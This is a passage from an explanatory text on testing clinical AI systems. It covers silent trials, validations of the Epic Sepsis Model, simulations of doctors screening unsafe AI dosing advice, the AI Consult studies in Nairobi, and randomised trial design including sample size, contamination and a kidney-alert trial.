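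Two months is too short to learn which of those patients had cancer. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1 per cent did, and measured sensitivity on the X-rays of 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed lung cancer. They included only cancers for which the original report had described an abnormality, so the 96 per cent figure does not cover cancers that radiologists had overlooked. The silent run measured workload directly, but the accuracy estimate still depended on old records and an assumed cancer rate.

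### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers published a thorough test of it. Epic Systems, which makes widely used software for patient records, released the first version in 2018. The model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. It does not recommend treatment, but its history shows what a hospital can miss without a careful local test.

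*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) checked the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that prove correct, was 12 per cent. The model caught 183 patients, or 7 per cent of those with sepsis, whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

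The gap between the two AUCs came largely from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model thus learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place once they suspect sepsis.

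In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much later predictions affected a model's score. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9 per cent of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
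|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before clinicians ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5 per cent of alerts were correct, about the same as picking patients at random. Some of the fall may be because little data exists early in a stay. But in 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so they learned little from most warnings that came after those orders. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer,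 Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two Texas emergency departments, where sensitivity was 15 per cent and the median warning time was zero minutes.

A silent trial that counted every score until discharge would have missed this. The hospital would have found an AUC of 0.87 and probably switched on the alerts. Testers have to log when the model made each prediction and when clinicians first acted, and they should count only the predictions made before that action.

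Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had acted, so this version does seem to add something to clinicians' judgement. But at a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Each system had first tuned the model on its own patients, and that threshold was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital can't just copy another's setting.

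At all four sites the new version was already sending alerts, and only the old one ran silently for comparison. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. The alerts could therefore have caused some of the new version's predictions to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

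### The AI Clinician on live data

The AI Clinician, the sepsis policy for fluids and vasopressors, has its own silent study, XP1. Imperial College London's registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, describes a test at two National Health Service trusts in London. The software reads live patient records, but the treating doctors do not see its recommendations. Off-duty intensive care doctors review batches of patient data instead.

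Each reviewer first enters the rates of fluid and vasopressor they would choose. They then see the AI Clinician's dose, say whether they would change their own, and rate the software's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". Asking for a dose both before and after distinguishes reviewers who already agreed with the software from those who changed their answer after seeing its dose. A reviewer may move towards the software's dose because the advice was good or because they deferred to it.

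The study also measures how often the essential data is available around the clock, how long the system takes to respond, and how often it freezes or loses its connection. These measurements matter because the policy was developed on complete past records. The study excludes patients who are not meant to receive full active care or whom doctors do not expect to survive for 24 hours. A live study has to rely on a doctor's judgement for this, whereas the developers could use hindsight to clean their training data.

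Imperial College London lists the study as enrolling, with a target of 15 patients. The registry entry describes the design and planned measures but has no results, so it doesn't show how often the software had the data it needed or how much its doses differed from the reviewers'. The entry also repeats the team's estimate, from earlier work on past records, that the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by 10 per cent in relative terms. A silent study of any size can't test that estimate.

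### Agreement with clinicians is not benefit

Silent mode works better for testing predictions than for testing treatment policies. As with past records, the log contains only what happened after the clinician's dose, not what would have happened after the policy's. Testers can measure how closely the policy's doses match the clinician's, but a mismatch may be due to an error by either one.

Disagreements also add up. Suppose the policy and the clinician agree on 80 per cent of decisions, and that each decision is independent of the others. The share of patients whose treatment follows the policy through a 72-hour course of 18 four-hour steps is

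0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.018

or about 2 per cent. Nearly half of patients have left the policy's course after only three steps. Even with 95 per cent agreement, only 40 per cent would follow it to the end. In practice agreement probably clusters in stable patients who need little treatment, so more than 2 per cent might stay on course, but they would mostly be the patients for whom the choice of policy matters least.

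After the policy first disagrees with the clinician, it responds to a patient whose condition reflects the clinician's decisions. Each recommendation is then only a first step from that condition, so testers never see the situations that the policy's own earlier doses would have caused.

The three-day insulin example shows how misleading this can be. The learned policy raised the dose of a man with diabetes by 8 units at a time, and he woke with low blood sugar. In silent mode he would receive the clinicians' 4-unit increases instead, and his morning readings would be 180, 160 and 120. On those readings the policy would recommend an increase, another increase and no change, exactly as the clinicians did. If testers scored only the direction of each change, concordance would be 100 per cent. Comparing exact doses would reveal that the policy's increases were twice as large, but the log would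 contain no low reading to show that this was dangerous.

Testers can also use the log for off-policy evaluation. The log improves on a research database because it contains the inputs the software would have had. But confounding remains, and few patients' treatment matches the policy for long. Comparing deaths among patients whose doctors happened to agree with the hidden policy would have the same weakness as the AI Clinician's original mortality plot.

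A silent trial can still give good reasons to stop a treatment policy. Testers can count how often the policy lacks an essential input and how often patients differ from those in its training data. They can check whether its recommended dose jumps when a late laboratory result arrives. They can also apply hazard definitions, such as the four for sepsis, to live recommendations, and ask specialists to review the largest disagreements with clinicians before anyone acts on the recommendations.

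A silent trial can't show how staff would respond to the advice. A doctor might ignore a sound recommendation or follow an unsafe one, and researchers can observe that only when doctors see the output. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, notes that silent trials can inform hypotheses about workflow but can't directly establish that software saves pathologists time.

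## Clinicians deciding with the system's advice

Once clinicians can see a system's advice, it can affect patients, even though a clinician still has to approve each dose. Testers can measure how well the clinician screens that advice using two error rates. The miss rate is the share of unsafe recommendations the clinician approves. The false rejection rate is the share of safe recommendations the clinician blocks. Testers need both because a clinician who rejected every recommendation would never miss an unsafe dose but would get no benefit from the system.

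Researchers can't deliberately give bad advice to doctors who are treating real patients, so they measure these rates in simulations.

### A simulated ward round

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care physicians at Imperial College London. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the nurse. The physician examined the patient and chose the rates of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the physician chose again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it, which distinguished advice they merely disagreed with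 from advice they considered dangerous.

The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using a real AI system. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. The physicians believed that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on live patients.

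| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the dose | 83% | 29% |
| Physician wanted a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Either of these | 92% | Not reported |

The 92 per cent figure assumes that a senior colleague would have rejected the unsafe dose, and the rise from 83 per cent could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The paper's abstract compares 92 per cent for unsafe advice with 29 per cent for safe advice, but only the first figure includes requests for help. On the same basis, the figure for safe advice must be between 36 and 65 per cent.

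Physicians with less than five years of intensive care experience stopped unsafe doses about as often as their seniors (79 and 83 per cent), but asked for a second opinion far more often (in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent).

In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. An earlier account of the experiment, *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), reports that two of the 38 physicians, both junior, went from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it.

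A physician can also refuse a dose and still be swayed by it. Physicians changed their own prescription in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the advice. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The researchers measured influence with this formula:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they copied it. Suppose a physician plans a dose of 0.20, sees an unsafe recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.28. The influence is 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. This physician would count as having stopped the unsafe dose, but the patient would still get 40 per cent more of the drug than the physician first intended. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

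### Where the physicians looked

Developers often attach explanations to a recommendation, partly hoping that clinicians will recognise bad advice from the reasons given for it. The screen in the simulation showed four explanations at once: how much better the system rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five measurements that mattered most, and the three most influential past cases.

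Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the gaze of the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a gap that could be due to chance in so small a group. Physicians also did not go back to the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice.

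The physicians rated the explanations as useful overall, with a score of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, so a survey alone would be a poor way to find out whether explanations help.

This is weak evidence that explanations are useless. Fixations show where someone looked but don't measure what they understood, and a glance may be enough to see that an explanation makes no sense. Senior physicians were also underrepresented in the eye-tracked group, making up 32 per cent of it compared with 55 per cent of all participants. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a hospital could rely on explanations to catch unsafe doses.

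### The filter applied to 1,000 recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 2 per cent of them unsafe, and physicians stop 83 per cent of the unsafe ones and 29 per cent of the safe ones, as in the simulation.

| | Recommendations | Stopped | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Safe | 980 | 284 | 696 |
| Total | 1,000 | 301 | 699 |

Physicians accept about 3 of the 20 unsafe recommendations, which reduces the unsafe share from 2 per cent of all recommendations to about 0.5 per cent of the accepted ones. However, they also reject about 284 safe recommendations, so only one in 18 of those they reject is unsafe.

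Misses also add up over a course of treatment. If a patient's treatment involves 18 decisions, one every four hours, and each carries these risks independently, about 6 per cent of patients would receive at least one unsafe dose, compared with about 30 per cent without the physician.

How much the 284 rejections matter depends on how good the advice is. If the system's safe doses are better than the physician's own, patients miss much of the benefit, probably most often where the system departs from normal practice. The hospital loses only some time if the doses are no better. Festor and colleagues wrote in 2023 that clinicians may not be able to tell a better idea from a dangerous one.

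### Why real wards may be worse or better

One recommendation in three was unsafe in the simulation. If only one in 50 were unsafe, a doctor might see sound advice for days and gradually stop checking it. The participants also had only six cases, no time pressure and researchers watching them, unlike a doctor at the end of a night shift. The unsafe doses were extreme by design, and a dose only a third too high would be harder to notice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made physicians look better at stopping unsafe ones.

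Studies of automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, add to this concern. In one earlier experiment on skin problems, only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4o is now an old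 model, but the researchers planted the errors, so the trial tested how doctors respond to mistakes rather than how often a model makes them.

Real wards also have protections that the simulation lacked. A senior colleague can come to the bedside, and doctors can watch how a patient responds before changing a dose again. The only nurse in the simulation read from a script. On a real ward, intensive care doctors usually set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the vasopressor, so the nurse could reduce an excessive dose as the pressure rose.

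Nobody knows the net effect of these differences. If the miss rate on a real ward were 50 per cent, clinicians would miss 10 of the 20 unsafe recommendations instead of 3. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers want organisations to test people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Such tests would show how the miss rate changes with the quality of the advice.

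### How advice shifts a prescription

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of advice on a larger group of doctors. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients described in writing. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by AI, or the AI dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

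| Advice shown | Average shift in fluid (mL/hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are differences from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. They were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for the other doctors' doses. This result doesn't prove that doctors trust software more than colleagues, because the two sources recommended different doses. The explanation made almost no difference. Doctors with more experience or a more favourable view of AI did not follow the advice noticeably more closely.

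Advice also made doctors' prescriptions more similar to one another when the recommended dose was lower than usual practice, and more varied when it was higher. A hospital that adopts such a system to standardise treatment could therefore make it more varied for some patients.

The correct dose for these patients is unknown, so the study can't show whether the shifts would have helped or harmed them. Doctors also spent only about 80 seconds on each case and couldn't see how the patient responded.

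### The AI Clinician at the bedside

Imperial College London planned to follow XP1, its silent study of the AI Clinician, with a bedside study called XP2. According to *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary from England's Health Research Authority, XP2 would show clinicians the system's recommendations to find out whether they accept the tool and whether it works technically.

*AI Clinician XP2*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the study's registry entry, describes a plan to run the software in real time on dedicated computers beside patients in four intensive care units at two National Health Service trusts. Patients would have to be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, and XP1's exclusions for limited care and expected early death would apply again. The planned enrolment was 64, which seems to cover both doctors and patients.

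Only consultants, fellows and senior registrars would use the system, and the investigators left nurses for later studies. This is cautious for a first live test, but it excludes the least experienced doctors. In the simulation, the only two physicians persuaded to accept an unsafe dose were juniors.

XP2 was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial, not to show a benefit. Even if all 64 participants were patients and none came to harm, the true rate of harm could still be almost 5 per cent.

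The study may never have started. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as "not yet enrolling", and another copy of *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, gives its status as unknown. The study was planned for February to June 2023, and nobody has updated the entry since the planned start date. The team does not appear to have published any results, so eight years after the AI Clinician paper there is no public evidence of how doctors use its advice on real patients.

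### AI Consult in Nairobi

A much larger live study in primary care tested a language model instead of a learned dosing policy. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each visit. When a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician may open. Red brings up a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still leave their decision unchanged.

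Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, AI Consult. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

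After an introductory first month, Penda began coaching clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic demonstrated it, managers followed up with individuals, and each clinician learned how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The error rates below are for the coached period. They are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its estimates of the number of visits needed to avert one error.

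| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Reduction before coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 16.7% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 13.8% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 4.3% |

Before coaching, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool also left at least one red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same share as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. This share later fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

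Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but during the first month Penda revised the model's instructions and fixed a fault that had slowed its responses. Clinicians also had more time to get used to the tool. Penda did not randomly assign the coaching, so the study can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

The physicians rated visits from written notes, without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the apparent reduction in errors may therefore reflect better records of the same care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

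Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those treated with the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others (p = 0.23). Only about 39 per cent of patients answered the call. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and none showed AI Consult's advice causing harm. One concerned an infant who died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts about breathing and oxygen. This happened early in the introductory period, when red alerts did not appear reliably on clinicians' screens, and it is unclear whether anyone saw the alerts about the infant.

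### The randomised follow-up

Four days after that study ended, another team began a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The team measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis.

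Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool (95 per cent interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither result is clear evidence of a difference. The direction probably changed after adjustment because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group.

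The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, a halving of failures from 2 to 1 per cent. Its estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Some control clinicians had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study and learned from it, which would make the groups more alike.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits again found better work with the tool. The odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. As in the first study, the records improved without a detectable change in patient outcomes.

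Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial to assess how well clinicians filtered the system's advice. They judged 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. They had rated the advice neutral or worse in only 82 alerts, so at least 634 of the unjustified choices involved sound advice. In these clinics, rejecting or only partly following good advice was a much more common error than accepting bad advice.

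### What an early live study should report

DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline by Vasey and colleagues, is meant for small live studies at this stage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its four main concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers have to describe the intended patients and users, current practice, and where the system fits into care. They should also report its errors, how often users disagreed with it and why, and how users' performance changed with practice.

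Other guidelines cover the next stage. SPIRIT-AI applies to trial protocols and CONSORT-AI to reports of trial results, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

The Nairobi study shows why these details matter. If it had reported only the average reduction in treatment errors, readers would not have seen that the effect was weak before coaching, and a hospital that installed the software without coaching might have expected too much. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and sets no passing score, so even when a study follows it completely, a hospital still has to decide whether a miss rate of 17 per cent is acceptable.

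### Results for the pair and for the system alone

Good results at this stage reflect the clinician and the system together, and may be weak evidence about the system alone. Suppose a system gives unsafe advice in 10 per cent of cases and physicians stop 83 per cent of it. An unsafe dose then reaches the patient in 1.7 per cent of cases. A much better system, which gives unsafe advice in only 2 per cent of cases, would do slightly worse than this if it acted alone. Without physicians checking its advice, the first system would give almost six times as many unsafe doses.

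A clinician using the system can also do worse than the system alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Comparing only physicians with and without the model would have suggested that it had little to offer.

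A developer who wants to remove physician review, as with prescription renewals in Utah, needs separate results for the system's advice before clinicians change it. Testers can get these results by recording the clinician's first choice, the system's recommendation and the final decision, and by having experts rate every recommendation, including those the clinician rejected.

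## Randomised trials: design and the evidence in acute care

A randomised trial removes confounding, because chance decides which patients get care with the system. In the invented drug example from the section on past records, a helpful drug looked lethal because clinicians gave it mostly to severe cases. If a coin flip had decided who got the drug, each group of 1,000 would have contained about 500 mild and 500 severe cases, and the analyst would have seen the true benefit even without a record of severity.

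This protection applies only to the groups formed by random assignment. Investigators therefore usually analyse every patient in the assigned group, even if the clinician ignored the system's advice. This *intention-to-treat* analysis measures the effect of giving clinicians the system. If analysts instead compared patients whose clinicians followed the advice with everyone else, clinicians' choices would again determine the groups.

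### Patients, clinicians or wards

Randomising individual patients gives the most information per patient, but the same doctor may then treat both groups. A doctor who sees the system's advice for one patient may remember it when treating a patient in the control group. This is called contamination, and it makes the two groups more alike.

Randomising clinicians, as the Nairobi trial of AI Consult did, reduces contamination. This works less well in a hospital, where one patient may see many doctors in a week. Some trials have each clinician work both with and without the system. Tundra Space's *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Generative AI-Assisted Multidisciplinary Decision Support* describes a pilot of this kind in intensive care with 15 participants. Some contamination remains, because doctors who have the system first can't unlearn what they learned from it.

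Investigators can also randomise whole wards or hospitals, known as clusters. Contamination is then rare, but patients on one ward share staff and habits, so each extra patient adds less information. The required number of patients grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so the trial needs twice as many patients.

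### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 30 per cent of patients die with usual care, and investigators hope a system will lower this to 27 per cent. They want 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of that size. They also accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if the system does nothing. The number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

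where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level, 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. With 0.30 and 0.27, n is about 3,550.

That figure applies only if the system changes every patient's care. Often it will recommend what the clinician would have done anyway, or the clinician will overrule it, as often happened in Nairobi. If care changes for 40 per cent of patients, and mortality falls by 3 percentage points among those patients only, the difference between the groups shrinks to 1.2 points.

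| Patients whose care changes | Mortality with the system | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.0% | 3,550 |
| 70% | 27.9% | 7,300 |
| 40% | 28.8% | 22,600 |
| 10% | 29.7% | 365,000 |

The required sample size rises quickly as the expected difference between groups shrinks, because it is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. Contamination also reduces the difference. If control patients indirectly receive half the benefit, the trial needs about four times as many people. Insulin trials can be far smaller because a glucose sensor provides a result every few minutes.

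### Superiority, non-inferiority and stopping early

A superiority trial tests whether a system is better than usual care, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Non-inferiority trials suit systems whose main advantage is saving time or money. With a margin of 3 percentage points for the death rate, the system passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below 3 points.

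Overruling a system's advice is particularly dangerous in a non-inferiority trial because it can hide the harm the system would do on its own. If a system's doses would raise mortality from 30 to 36 per cent, but clinicians follow them for only 40 per cent of patients, mortality in the trial rises to 32.4 per cent. With a wide enough margin and enough patients, the system passes. A hospital that then removed the clinicians would see mortality rise by the full 6 percentage points. The same dilution is less dangerous in a superiority trial, where it makes a good system look ineffective.

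Investigators also have to decide when to stop a trial early. They can't stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, because each look at the results is another chance of a false positive. With one look halfway and another at the end, the chance rises from 5 to about 8 per cent. Trials therefore set stricter thresholds for early looks and usually give the interim results to an independent safety board. Many require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

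### Kidney alerts in six hospitals

A trial of a simple alert shows how much these choices matter. Doctors often miss acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of much of the kidneys' ability to filter blood, because it causes no symptoms. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that told clinicians when a patient met the criteria for the condition. The software applied a fixed rule to levels of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and did not learn from data. The alert linked to a list of low-risk tests but did not recommend doses.

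The trial enrolled 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Patients had a median of seven clinicians who could receive the alert, so the team randomised patients rather than clinicians. For the control group, the software generated silent alerts that clinicians didn't see, which let the team count how often an alert would have appeared. The team had calculated that 2,512 patients per group would give 90 per cent power to detect a fall in bad outcomes from 24.5 to 19.6 per cent, and increased the sample size by 20 per cent to allow for contamination. They acknowledge that extra patients make the estimate more precise but don't remove the bias from contamination.

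Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9 per cent of the control group (relative risk 1.02, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians had noticed the alerts, since they recorded the diagnosis more often (70 per cent against 63 per cent) and ordered slightly more intravenous fluids and urine tests.

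The average concealed a difference between hospitals. The teaching figures below come from subtracting the non-teaching hospitals from the totals.

| Hospitals | Patients | Died within 14 days, alert | Died within 14 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Two non-teaching | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| All six | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the control group (relative risk 1.82, 95 per cent interval 1.22 to 2.72). The difference in deaths at the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance.

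The team first checked that nobody had swapped the group labels. They then tested whether extra fluids, drug exposure, kidney consultations, the type of clinician or the burden of other alerts could account for the deaths, and none did. Wilson writes in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021) that the investigators also reviewed every death at those hospitals and found no common cause. The remaining possible explanations are that the alert distracted staff from more important care, that it pushed them into unnecessary action, or that larger hospitals have safeguards that smaller ones lack.

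Chance remains a plausible explanation for the higher death rate. The team had planned to compare hospitals, but divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, so with a p-value of 0.003 for deaths, the probability of so strong a difference arising by chance in at least one pair is at most about 4.5 per cent, or more if one also counts the other outcomes the team could have examined. But the 8.6 per cent death rate in the control group matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, so it was not unusually low. Still, it is hard to see how such small changes in care could nearly double the death rate. If the alert did cause harm, the true effect was probably smaller than the estimate.

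The stopping rule could not have caught the problem. The trial was to stop at p ≤ 0.005 for harm or p ≤ 0.001 for benefit, but the only formal interim analysis pooled the hospitals and, by Wilson's account, took place before the two non-teaching hospitals had joined. Coons, who covered the study for Relias Media, reported that for a later trial Wilson planned a separate interim safety analysis at the non-teaching hospitals.

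The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because an alert that only gave information seemed to carry minimal risk. Wilson now finds it strange that a hospital might be free to switch on such an alert without oversight but not to study it rigorously.

Later studies have not shown that alerts for acute kidney injury save lives. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no lower mortality with alerts, though kidney injury progressed less often. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a trial with 2,208 patients, found that an alert combined with a set of recommended measures changed care but did not improve outcomes.

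Wilson's group then tried a more specific alert, for patients taking drugs that can damage the kidneys. Zoler's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* reports that, in that trial of more than 5,000 patients, clinicians stopped more of the drugs and one subgroup did better. That benefit deserves the same caution as the harm in the earlier subgroup.

### TREWS and the promptly answered alert

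The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, alerts clinicians that a patient may have sepsis and asks them to confirm or dismiss the alert. Its best-known study followed patients prospectively at five hospitals but did not randomise them. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that 6,877 patients in the study met the criteria for sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent.

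Every patient in this comparison had an alert, but the patients differed in how quickly someone answered it. Suppose alerts have no effect, and 2,000 patients with alerts are split evenly between well-staffed and overstretched wards.

| | Answered promptly | Died | Answered late or never | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed wards | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Overstretched wards | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
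| All patients | 1,200 | 160 (13.3%) | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |

Prompt answers appear to save 4.2 patients in every 100, even though the speed of the answer makes no difference on either kind of ward. The TREWS researchers adjusted for many recorded differences, but records may not show how busy a nurse was at the time. Co-author Roy Adams told Freethink, in *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. The article says the researchers call the result an association, and it gives overwhelmed care teams as a possible cause of late answers. Bias could also make prompt answers look less helpful than they are, if clinicians answer fastest for the patients who look most ill.

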